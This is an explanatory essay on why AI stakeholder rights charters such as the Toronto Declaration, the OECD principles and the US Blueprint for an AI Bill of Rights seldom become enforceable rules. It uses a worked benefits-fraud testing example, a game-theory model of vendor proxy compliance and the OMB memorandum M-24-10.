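# Why stakeholder rights charters for AI rarely become enforceable technical requirements

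## The charters and what it takes to enforce one

A rights charter for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published statement of what organisations owe people when they use AI on them or around them. Each promise in a charter is a clause. A clause might promise that a job applicant will learn when software has ranked her, or that a human will review a result she disputes. Civil society groups, trade unions, companies and governments have published charters since about 2014, nearly always without legal force. The duty-holder, meaning the organisation that would have to comply, can usually ignore a clause without legal consequences unless an existing law covers the same issue.

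### Civil rights and human rights groups

The first charters were about "big data", the term people used before "AI" displaced it. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a history of the US government's rules for its own use of AI, treat 2014 as the turning point, when civil rights groups, officials, journalists and academics began to look seriously at the harm that data-driven decisions could do. On 27 February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of the subject, fourteen organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, published the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, addressed to both companies and government. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), national civil rights organisations had never before spoken publicly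 about what privacy and big data meant for communities of colour, women and other disadvantaged groups.

The five principles are each a short paragraph. In one, the coalition wrote that computerised decision-making in employment, health, education and lending "must operate fairly for all communities", and that independent review "and other remedies" might be necessary to ensure this. In another, it wrote that everyone should be able to see the data behind important decisions about them and correct it when it is wrong. The coalition also wanted "robust audit mechanisms" for surveillance and profiling tools, but did not specify who would do the auditing or against what criteria.

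In May 2018, Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, launched the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, a longer and more legal document. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation were early endorsers, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). Its drafters took the position that binding rules already existed. International human rights law obliges states to prevent discrimination and gives companies a responsibility to respect rights, so the task was to apply that law to machine learning, the kind of AI in which software learns patterns from data.

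Several of the Declaration's 59 paragraphs are quite specific. Developers should submit systems with a significant risk of human rights abuse to independent third-party audits. If a company cannot reduce the risk of discrimination enough, it should not deploy the system in that context. States should provide remedies to victims, including, where appropriate, compensation and sanctions against those responsible. But the Declaration uses "obligations" for states and "responsibilities" for companies. A company that deploys a system against the Declaration's advice breaks a rule only if some state has turned that advice into law, which is why the Declaration also calls on states to regulate.

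### Unions

In *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, offered unions, shop stewards and workers "a set of concrete demands" about AI in the workplace. Some of the ten headings are as broad as those in any other charter, such as making AI serve people and planet and sharing its benefits, but the sub-clauses are more specific. In the Spanish edition, *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, workers have a right to appeal against an algorithm's decision and have a human review it, and a right to an explanation when employers use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Employers should also consult workers before introducing such systems.

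In its oddest sub-clause, which resembles an engineering specification, UNI suggested building an algorithm called "8798" into AI systems. The name apparently joins the numbers of two International Labour Organization conventions, on freedom of association and on collective bargaining. The algorithm would check whether the system was being used in keeping with workers' rights and shut it down if not. The text gives no method by which software could measure respect for collective bargaining. However, UNI also intended unions to write its principles into collective agreements, which offer a way to enforce them without a legislature. Unions have continued to publish charters. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, released one in October 2025 and explicitly called for "accountability with meaningful enforcement" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

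### Governments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich member countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from government, industry, unions, civil society and universities had worked on the principles beforehand. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles themselves in May 2024. In their current form the five values-based principles are:

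1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Those who build, use or feel the effects of AI should pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as smaller inequalities and a healthier natural environment.
2. Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy counted among them. "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in a system's life, should respect these values throughout and put safeguards such as human oversight in place.
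3. Transparency and explainability. AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system. Where feasible and useful, they should explain in plain terms what led to an output. People whom the output harms should have enough information to challenge it.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, and humans should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks causing undue harm.
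5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper working of their systems, keep data, processes and decisions traceable, and manage risk in every phase.

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it. The second, third and fifth principles also leave room for discretion because they ask for measures suited to the context and consistent with the state of the art, and in practice the duty-holder is the first judge of both.

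The American counterpart came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science advisers, in October 2022. The office's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* speaks directly to the member of the public as "you". It also has five principles:

1. Safe and effective systems. Developers should consult the communities concerned, test a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and accept that the outcome may be not to deploy it at all.
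2. Algorithmic discrimination protections. Nobody should face discrimination by algorithms, and those who design, develop and deploy automated systems should take continuous measures to prevent it.
3. Data privacy. People should have a say over the use of their data, developers should collect only what the context strictly requires, and employers, schools and landlords should not use continuous surveillance where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.
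4. Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
5. Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback. People should be able to opt out in favour of a human where appropriate, and to reach someone who can quickly consider and remedy a problem.

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. It comes with a handbook of practices, *From Principles to Practice*, which is more help than most charters offer. All five principles provide for reporting, but only "whenever possible". In a disclaimer on the page *About this Document*, the science office called the Blueprint non-binding and not US government policy. Under the rest of the disclaimer, which lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs quoted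 in the National Law Review, the Blueprint creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government or any other person.

### What the guidelines agreed on by 2019

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), researchers at ETH Zurich, tested whether AI ethics guidelines around the world were converging. They found 84 documents containing principles or guidelines, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, but only one came from a federation of unions. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while Africa and South America were represented only through international bodies.

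The researchers then sorted the contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity appeared in only six, the fewest of any principle.

These numbers show less agreement than they appear to. A document counted towards justice and fairness if it dealt with bias, equality, accessibility, redress or the distribution of benefits, so two of the 68 could have recommended entirely different things. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to put them into practice. On transparency, the most common principle, some documents called for organisations to disclose source code, while others called for disclosure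 of how they used data, a system's limitations, who was responsible for it, or how much money had gone into it. Proposals to achieve transparency through audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

They also counted whom the documents were for, which bears more directly on enforcement. Thirteen documents did not specify an audience, and 24 were meant only for the issuer's own circle, such as its members or employees. The sample isn't limited to charters, though. It includes policy reports alongside the Toronto Declaration and UNI's ten principles, and readers wouldn't expect a report to name a duty-holder.

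The consultant Roger Clarke, who compiled 22 sets of principles at about the same time, was blunter. His *Principles for AI* (2019) argues that such documents oblige no organisation to do anything, that nobody can enforce them, and that any influence they have comes from the threat of public disquiet. Seven years later, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) still found scholars describing a persistent gap between principles and practice.

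### One clause, from principle to sanction

People who argue about that gap often use "principle", "law", "standard", "audit" and "sanction" loosely, but the differences between them matter. The Blueprint's second principle, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms", can serve as an example.

A case from the 1980s shows what the clause is meant to prevent. A British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to help sort applications, based on the school's own past decisions. Those decisions had apparently favoured men and applicants without an immigrant background, so the program did the same, without anyone having to program the prejudice into it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, uses the case to explain how bias enters a system.

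If the Blueprint's clause had been in circulation at the time, it would have given the school a principle to aim for, but the school could have sincerely agreed with it and changed nothing.

A law would have bound the school. A legislature might forbid medical schools to use admissions programs that put women at an unjustified disadvantage, and empower a court or regulator to act when a school uses one. But the law would probably still not specify how to tell whether a program does this.

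That is the job of a technical standard, a specification that experts agree on in a standards body. It might prescribe which groups to compare, how many applicants a fair test needs, and which formula to use. Suppose 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women get an interview, so the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. The program fails if the threshold, the value that a measured result must reach, is 80 per cent, and passes if it is 60 per cent. The principle doesn't determine the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

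In an audit, someone other than the team that built the program checks it against stated criteria, in this case by running the prescribed comparison on the school's real applicants. A sanction is a consequence the school faces if the program fails the audit or is never audited, such as a fine, an order to stop using the program, or compensation for the applicants it wrongly turned away.

Each of the five can exist without the others. Companies follow technical standards that no law requires, and an auditor can write a damning report that has no consequences. An enforceable requirement needs all five to work together in a rule that specifies who must do what, which systems are covered, how to test compliance, and what happens after a failure.

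The Blueprint's clause partly meets that measure. It names designers, developers and deployers, and it calls for independent evaluation and disparity testing, which means comparing a system's results across groups. But it sets no threshold and no consequence for a developer who skips the test. The Toronto Declaration mentions audits, technical standards and sanctions, but leaves governments and companies to supply them.

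The clauses have had different outcomes since publication. Parts of the Blueprint went into a 2024 memorandum that bound US federal agencies. Friedler, who co-wrote the Blueprint, and Selbst show that the memorandum's 2025 replacement under President Trump kept the rule that an agency must stop using AI that falls short of the requirements. The European Union, among others, adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, according to the OECD, though a definition doesn't require anyone to do anything. UNI's demands went into collective bargaining. Many other clauses have gone little further, including some worded almost identically to those that did. What happened to each kind of clause, and why did the outcomes differ so much?

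## Turning a charter clause into a requirement

Before a court, regulator or arbitrator can enforce a charter clause, someone has to answer five questions about it:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. Which systems does the duty cover?
3. What must the duty-holder do, or what must be true of the system? The answer needs a test and, if the test produces a number, a threshold.
4. What evidence must the duty-holder produce, and who checks it?
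5. What follows a failure, and who can set that consequence in motion?

One missing answer is enough to stall a rule. If only a regulator may act on a failure and that regulator has no staff, good answers to the other four questions make little difference. Some documents, such as Friedler and Selbst's "intermediate instrument", answer a few of the questions and leave the rest to others.

Engineers who write controls for AI systems work from a similar list. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes rewriting any governance norm as seven items: who acts, what the action is, what it affects, under what condition, what the control decides, what record it leaves, and who answers for it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy supplies, but only from approved vendors. The software can check the vendor against a list before it creates an order and keep a signed record,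 and the company can make the procurement department responsible. A second norm in Koch's example, that the ranking of suppliers should stay fair, explainable and contestable, doesn't fit the seven items. Koch considers it too open-ended for an automatic check and leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review.

Koch's list doesn't cover what happens to the responsible department when a control fails, because it is meant for organisations that police themselves. A charter makes demands on others, so its supporters also need to address the consequences of failure.

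### Five kinds of clause

How much work remains depends on what a clause promises. Most charter clauses fall into one of five kinds.

| Kind of clause | Example | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Property of a system | The OECD principle that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe | The test, the threshold, and who is responsible when several companies built the system |
| Procedure | The Blueprint's call to test a system before deployment | How thorough the procedure must be, which results count as bad, and who reads the report |
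| Entitlement of an individual | UNI Global Union's right to have a human review an algorithm's decision | Which decisions count, how soon the review must happen, and where to go if the employer refuses |
| Collective power | UNI's demand that employers consult workers before introducing AI | Who speaks for the group, at what stage, and whether the employer has to change anything |
| Ban | The Blueprint's warning against continuous surveillance where it is likely to limit people's rights | What falls under the ban, which exceptions apply, and how anyone would find out |

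A ban needs no threshold, so people argue about its scope instead. An employer who takes a screenshot of every worker's computer once an hour can argue that this isn't "continuous" monitoring. An entitlement gives somebody a personal reason to enforce it, but she can do so only if she knows that software was involved. Procedures are the easiest to check but also the easiest to follow without achieving their purpose, since a company can run a poor test and file the report.

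Clauses about consultation leave developers a lot of room when they don't define a procedure. The Blueprint is one of many documents that call for developers to consult the people a system affects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared that guidance with what developers do, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI, and long interviews with ten of them. In their guidance, 26 of the 29 organisations presented involvement as a way to shift decision-making power towards the people a system affects.

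Developers did involve outsiders, but mostly for other reasons. In the survey, 58 per cent had involved typical end-users of the system they described. Only 4 per cent had involved the general public, although 28 per cent acknowledged that their system affected it. Similarly, 11 per cent had involved people who were affected by the system but didn't use it, while 32 per cent acknowledged affecting such people. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not statistically significantly more likely to involve that group. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which come after someone has decided what the system is for. No interviewee described making that decision jointly with users or affected people.

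The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 came through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Kallina and colleagues suspect that people interested in stakeholder involvement were more likely to take part, in which case ordinary practice may be further from the guidance than it was in this sample. Many of these developers could still truthfully claim to have consulted stakeholders, because the usual wording doesn't exclude consulting customers about minor design choices, such as the colour of a button.

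### Testing a benefits-fraud tool

The Blueprint's demand that developers test systems for real-world use is a fairly clear procedure clause. To see what enforcing it would take, suppose a public agency pays housing benefit and buys software to flag claims that look fraudulent. A flag freezes the payment until an investigator reviews the claim, so a wrongful flag can cost an honest claimant a month's rent.

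A drafter first has to decide whether the duty falls on the vendor or the agency. The vendor can change the software, but only the agency has its own claims to test it on, and a tool that worked well in one city may work badly in another. If the duty falls on the agency, the requirement then needs a scope, such as software that flags benefit claims when a flag can delay, reduce or stop a payment. If the scope were "machine learning systems" instead, the agency could avoid the requirement by switching to a program with hand-written rules that makes the same mistakes.

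The phrase "real-world use" suggests testing the tool on a random sample of the agency's own recent claims. Caseworkers would have to investigate every claim in the sample, including those the tool didn't flag, to learn which were legitimate. Suppose they find 5,000 legitimate claims, of which the tool flagged 100, or 2.0 per cent.

Even this rate is one of several the drafter could choose. If the sample also contained 200 fraudulent claims and the tool caught 150, then 100 of its 250 flags, or 40 per cent, were wrong. Claimants care more about the 2 per cent, because it is the chance that an honest person gets flagged. An investigator working through the flags will notice the 40 per cent. Suppose the drafter sides with the claimants and requires that the tool wrongly flag no more than 2 per cent of legitimate claims.

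The sample gives only an estimate of the tool's true rate, because another 5,000 claims would have produced a slightly different number. For a measured rate p among n claims, the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 5,000, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

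The tool just passes if the rule is that the measured rate may not exceed 2 per cent, but fails if the rate has to be below 2 per cent. If the agency has to show that the true rate is under the limit, the whole interval must lie below 2 per cent. The tool then fails, and by this formula it could have passed only with 82 wrongful flags or fewer. If a regulator instead has to show that the true rate is over the limit, the tool passes, and would have passed with as many as 121. The gap between 82 and 121 comes entirely from who bears the burden of proof, which is a legal question though it looks like a statistical one.

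Sample size matters too. Suppose the agency bears the burden of proof and the vendor's adjusted tool wrongly flags 84 of 5,000 legitimate claims, or 1.68 per cent. The upper end of the interval is 2.04 per cent, so the tool fails. If the agency tests 10,000 claims and measures the same rate, the upper end falls to 1.93 per cent and the tool passes. The tool also passes if the agency keeps the 5,000 claims but persuades the drafter to accept 90 per cent confidence, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 1.645 and lowers the upper end to 1.98 per cent.

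When the regulator bears the burden of proof, a small sample makes it harder to show that a bad tool is in breach. Fifteen wrongful flags among 500 claims is a rate of 3 per cent, but the confidence interval starts at 1.5 per cent, so the regulator can't prove a breach. It could with 150 wrongful flags among 5,000 claims, because the larger sample narrows the interval.

None of this explains why the limit should be 2 per cent. At that rate, an agency with 300,000 legitimate claims a year would freeze 6,000 honest people's payments. A stricter limit would spare some of them but probably let more fraud through, and how to balance the two is a political decision.

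Once the drafter has also chosen who checks the results and what a failure costs, the requirement might read like this:

> An agency that uses software to flag benefit claims, where a flag can delay, reduce or stop a payment, must test the software before first use and every year afterwards. The test must use a random sample of the agency's own recent claims, including at least 10,000 legitimate ones. The software passes if the 95 per cent interval for the share of legitimate claims it flags is entirely below 2 per cent. The agency must give the national auditor the result for each claim. If the software fails, or the agency does not test it, the agency must stop using it within 30 days and release the frozen payments with interest. Any affected claimant may ask a tribunal to order this.

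The Blueprint calls for testing under real-world conditions and states a preference for independent evaluation. The drafter had to decide everything else, and another drafter could have decided each point differently without contradicting the Blueprint.

### Rival explanations for the gap

The fraud example shows that turning a charter clause into a requirement takes work, but people routinely do harder drafting. Researchers disagree about why so few clauses have been converted.

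Many blame vague wording for the difficulty of turning charter clauses into requirements. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed or worked with people who build AI in companies. More than 100 of the studies found the available tools and guidance too abstract to apply to real projects. *From What to How* (2019), an early review of AI ethics tools, also attributed part of the gap between principles and practice to subjectivity and a lack of standardisation, with people interpreting the components of each principle differently.

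If vagueness is the cause, better guidance and more tools should narrow the gap. More tools are now available. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) cited a 2019 review that had found 106 tools and methods. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found 938 in the OECD's online catalogue as of July 2025, though the two collections used different criteria. Most of the tools address transparency, fairness or robustness, and few address explainability, digital security or environmental impact.

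Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing and documentation had become more routine since about 2023, but studies from 2025 still reported that practitioners couldn't translate their company's policies into daily work. Schiff and colleagues listed the abundance of tools among the causes of the gap, because few people have time to work out which ones are good. Most of the other causes they list concern how companies organise work. Responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody in particular holds it, engineers and social scientists frame the same problem differently, and the people who build a system rarely sit with those who assess its effects. On this account, a perfectly worded clause could still go unimplemented because nobody is responsible for it.

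Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the problem lies in the concepts themselves, not just the wording. Fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning people can agree on the word and sincerely want incompatible things. Vague wording hides the disagreement, so the consensus Jobin and colleagues found doesn't carry over to anything more specific. Each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

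Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine, which also works from a few broad principles. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and can draw on centuries of codes and cases. They also have ethics committees and professional boards that turn principles into practice and punish misconduct. AI developers have none of this to a comparable degree. If Mittelstadt is right, people should disagree whenever someone proposes a measure or a threshold, and different sectors should end up with conflicting requirements for the same principle.

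Some evidence for this comes from people whose commitment is hard to doubt. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor-support organisations who design or oversee AI systems meant to detect or prevent human trafficking. Although they shared a purpose, they differed by profession and institution over which problems counted as ethical ones and what to do about them. The data are also ambiguous, since features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in consensual sex work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel blame institutional conditions more than the concepts, and 14 interviews in one unusual field can't separate the two. But the interviews do suggest that good intentions and a clear goal are not enough.

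Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine also supports a simpler explanation, that nobody has the authority to impose the rule. A doctor can lose her licence, but software developers in most countries don't need one, and their professional associations can do no more than expel them. Mittelstadt cited a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

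If this explanation is right, the same words will have different effects depending on who adopts them. Privacy is the best example. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners ranked principles, and privacy came first in all of them. They attribute this to existing privacy law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which practitioners in several European countries named as the source of their awareness. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 28 per cent of respondents said they involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements, and those respondents ranked this as their second most important reason. But privacy law is also older and more detailed than most law on AI, so better wording may partly explain privacy's high ranking. The rankings also measure what practitioners pay attention to, which may differ from what they do.

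Some researchers argue that charters are useful even without becoming enforceable requirements. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a proposal for audits inside companies, accepts the usual criticisms of AI principles but suggests using the principles as a "North Star" until more formal standards exist. Internal auditors would check a product against the company's own declared principles before release. A charter can also help prepare for regulation. Deng and colleagues found that companies often write policies and hire staff in anticipation of regulation, before anyone can enforce it.

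A related view is that binding rules are premature while the technology changes so fast. Deng and colleagues don't go that far, but they warn that static requirements can quickly become outdated and want regulation designed to evolve with the technology. If binding rules are premature, we would expect charters to influence the vocabulary of laws and standards years later, and legislators to rewrite any rules they fixed early. This view is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that an unenforced charter is still shaping the agenda. Mittelstadt saw a drawback to waiting, since companies' voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason not to regulate.

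Finally, the organisations that a rule would bind may not want it. Critics speak of "ethics washing" when ethics serves a company's reputation without constraining its decisions, and Wilfley and colleagues trace the charge through a series of authors since 2019. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023) gives it some support, drawing on interviews with 25 AI ethics practitioners, many of them current or former employees of technology companies. It reports that many companies had published principles but relatively few had changed how they worked. Companies put product launches first, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that determined rewards, and frequent reorganisations broke up the teams. In the review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

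A company can give a charter low priority without acting in bad faith. Schiff and colleagues preferred a more charitable reading, in which a company is a set of competing coalitions, some of them sincere. But a later version of their paper, which Gupta (2021) summarised in *Explaining the Principles to Practices Gap in AI*, added misaligned incentives to the causes of the gap between principles and practice.

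If resistance is the main cause, we would expect companies to adopt the easy, visible parts of a charter and avoid the binding ones. Binding rules wouldn't necessarily solve this. Deng and colleagues see signs in AI of a pattern found in research on American anti-discrimination law, where employers responded to ambiguous rules by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even when the employers' practices stayed the same.

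### A model of proxy compliance

Burnat and Davidson (2026) used game theory in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* to work out when this would happen. Their game has two players, a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that uses it. It also includes a regulator that follows fixed rules. The game runs in four steps.

1. The rules are in place before anyone moves. They set the size of the penalty, the strength of independent audits (Δ), and a floor for auditability, meaning how open to inspection a system must be before a deployer may buy it. The cost of switching to another vendor (s) is also given.
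2. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the system (t) and how much effort to put into reducing harm (e).
3. The deployer sees both choices, buys the system if it meets the floor, and decides how closely to monitor it (m).
4. Harm occurs or doesn't. The chance that usable evidence of it emerges rises with auditability and monitoring, and the vendor can expect a penalty in proportion to that chance plus the strength of independent audits.

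In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 − e, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and all the costs and the penalty have a weight of 1. The probability that evidence emerges is 1 − exp(−t − m), which approaches 1 as t and m grow.

Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last player to choose. Monitoring costs the deployer money and pays off only if evidence helps it recover its losses from the vendor. A deployer that can't credibly threaten to leave recovers less, and the model represents this by dividing the recoverable share by 1 + s. The deployer's best choice is then the m that satisfies

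m = (0.6 − e)/(1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m)

so a deployer that is more locked in monitors less.

The vendor anticipates this. Once its system meets the floor, more openness would bring no extra sales and would make a penalty more likely, so it stops at exactly t = 0.2. Its best level of effort against harm is

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

up to a maximum of 0.6, at which no harm is left. In the example, 0.6 is also the best level for society. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance when the vendor meets the visible floor and puts in less effort than that. Their three cases are:

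| Case | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Auditability (t) | Monitoring (m) | Effort against harm (e) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Auditability is the same in every row, so a buyer who checked only whether the system met the floor would see a compliant vendor each time, even though the probability of harm ranges from 0.37 to zero. Making it easier to switch cuts harm by about a quarter. Independent audits cut it more, and with these numbers a Δ of about 0.42 eliminates harm however locked in the deployer is. Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm work the same way, by adding to the vendor's expected costs through a channel it doesn't control. Raising the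 floor also helps, because a more open system makes evidence easier to find.

Of the five questions, the model gives the most weight to who checks the evidence and what follows a failure. This result depends partly on its assumptions. Harm in the model either happens or doesn't, and everyone agrees on which, so the disputes over meaning that worried Mittelstadt can't arise. There is one vendor and one round of play, which leaves out competition and reputation. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to data. They also caution that an audit can become a ritual if auditors depend on the companies they examine. They suggest testing the predictions in fields such as medical devices, credit scoring and public-sector hiring, but haven't run those tests.

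## Who must comply and for which systems: the US Blueprint and the federal memoranda

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint as voluntary guidance for anyone in government or business who creates, deploys or oversees an automated system. By the spring of 2024 federal agencies had orders to follow many of its practices or stop using the AI in question. The orders did not apply to companies, states or cities, and they covered fewer systems than the Blueprint.

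### The technical companion and its first year

Most of the Blueprint's detail is in its technical companion, the White House's *From Principles to Practice*. For each principle, the companion explains why it matters, gives examples of harm, and sets out what people should expect of automated systems. It offers these expectations as a starting point for more detailed standards that others would tailor to particular sectors.

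The Blueprint comes closest to setting a threshold in its companion's passage on testing, which Friedler and Selbst reprint. Developers should test a system under conditions as close as possible to real use, then compare it with the procedure it would replace, often people doing the job by hand. Human performance is the minimum the system must reach before deployment and maintain for as long as it runs. If caseworkers wrongly suspect 3 per cent of honest benefit claimants, a fraud tool that wrongly flags 4 per cent would fall short. Someone writing a binding rule would still have to decide which errors count, since the tool might also catch twice as much fraud.

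The science office was more cautious about the police and the security services. Its disclaimer placed no limits on lawful government activity, including law enforcement and intelligence. It also allowed that notice might be inappropriate where it would expose sources or methods. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* criticised the near total absence of plans for federal law enforcement, which already used AI extensively.

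The companion had little visible effect on its own. *Analyzing the Responses of U.S. Federal Agencies to the Blueprint* (2024), a study of public records from 15 federal departments after the Blueprint's release, found that five mentioned the Blueprint and 12 had taken steps in line with it, but found limited evidence that it had directly influenced them. Agencies had other reasons to act. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, already directed them to follow nine principles for government AI and to publish inventories of their AI uses, so a department could act in line with the Blueprint without having read it.

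Data & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023), a flyer from a research institute, credits the Blueprint with much more, including a California bill against algorithmic discrimination and Executive Order 14091 of February 2023, which told federal agencies to protect the public from such discrimination. The list is weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, because a policy can follow the Blueprint without resulting from it. But the executive order's definition of algorithmic discrimination did bind agencies in 2024.

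### How the Blueprint became an order

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) carries out the president's policies inside the federal government, and its memoranda bind agencies. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress directed OMB to write a memorandum, with public input, guiding agencies' use of AI, including how to reduce bias. OMB still hadn't done so by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act.

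In October 2023, in Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed OMB to include in its overdue guidance minimum risk-management practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB was to draw these, where appropriate, from the Blueprint and from a voluntary framework by the standards agency NIST. The order listed several practices, including public consultation, notice, monitoring, and human consideration after an adverse decision.

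OMB published a draft for comment two days later, so it had evidently been writing already. Friedler and Selbst argue that the draft drew mainly on the Blueprint. NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, while OMB, like the Blueprint, specified which harms agencies had to guard against. Friedler contributed to both the Blueprint and the memorandum, so she knows the history first-hand but also has a stake in it. Readers can, however, compare the sentences the two documents share.

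OMB issued the final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024. It applies to agencies, including independent regulators, and covers AI that they build, buy or have others run on their behalf. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer with primary responsibility for compliance. OMB exempted national security systems from the whole memorandum and intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

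M-24-10 placed no duties directly on software vendors. Agencies could ask vendors to "voluntarily" help bring existing products into compliance. An agency that couldn't see a vendor's code or data could query the product and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. OMB dealt with contract terms in separate memoranda.

### Which systems count

The Blueprint covers automated systems of any kind, because definitions of AI change quickly and simpler tools can do the same harm. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 uses a statutory definition of AI and adds that no system is too simple to qualify. It therefore covers even simple statistical formulas, such as those Veterans Affairs uses to estimate which patients are at risk. But it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an agency could avoid the memorandum's requirements by switching its fraud detection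 tool to hand-written rules.

The Blueprint and M-24-10 also cover only systems that affect people's lives enough. They list almost the same areas: civil rights and privacy, equal opportunities such as housing and jobs, and access to essential services. They differ on how much the system must contribute to that effect. Under the Blueprint, it is enough that a system could "meaningfully impact" people. M-24-10 counts AI as "rights-impacting" only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that has a legal or similarly significant effect.

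Suppose a fraud tool scores every benefit claim, and an investigator reads the score alongside bank records and an interview before freezing a payment. The Blueprint covers the tool because a high score could leave a family unable to pay its rent. The definition in M-24-10 requires the tool's output to be a "principal basis" for the decision, so the agency can argue that the score was one input among several. Whether the score was a principal basis is a matter of degree, and the agency is the first to judge it.

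OMB partly closed this gap with a list of uses that agencies had to presume were covered. The rights list included detecting benefit fraud, identifying suspects, screening job applicants, catching students who cheat, and assessing whether a child is safe with a parent. A second list covered "safety-impacting" uses, such as controlling dams or medical devices. The presumption was easier to meet than the definition, because it applied whenever the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The fraud score would probably meet that test. To take a listed system out of scope, the Chief AI Officer personally had to document a risk assessment of that system, report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary.

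### What agencies had to do

For every covered system, M-24-10 required an agency to:

1. write an impact assessment that states the purpose, the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data, and not use the AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks;
2. test the AI in a real-world context;
3. have an office that took no direct part in developing the system review the assessment and test results;
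4. monitor the system, and review and retest it at least once a year;
5. train the operators, and decide which actions need additional human oversight;
6. describe the system to the public in plain language.

For rights-impacting systems the agency also had to:

7. check for significant disparities between demographic groups, and reduce those that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias;
8. consult affected communities;
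9. notify people when the AI leads to an adverse decision about them;
10. offer human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable;
11. let people opt out in favour of a human, where practicable.

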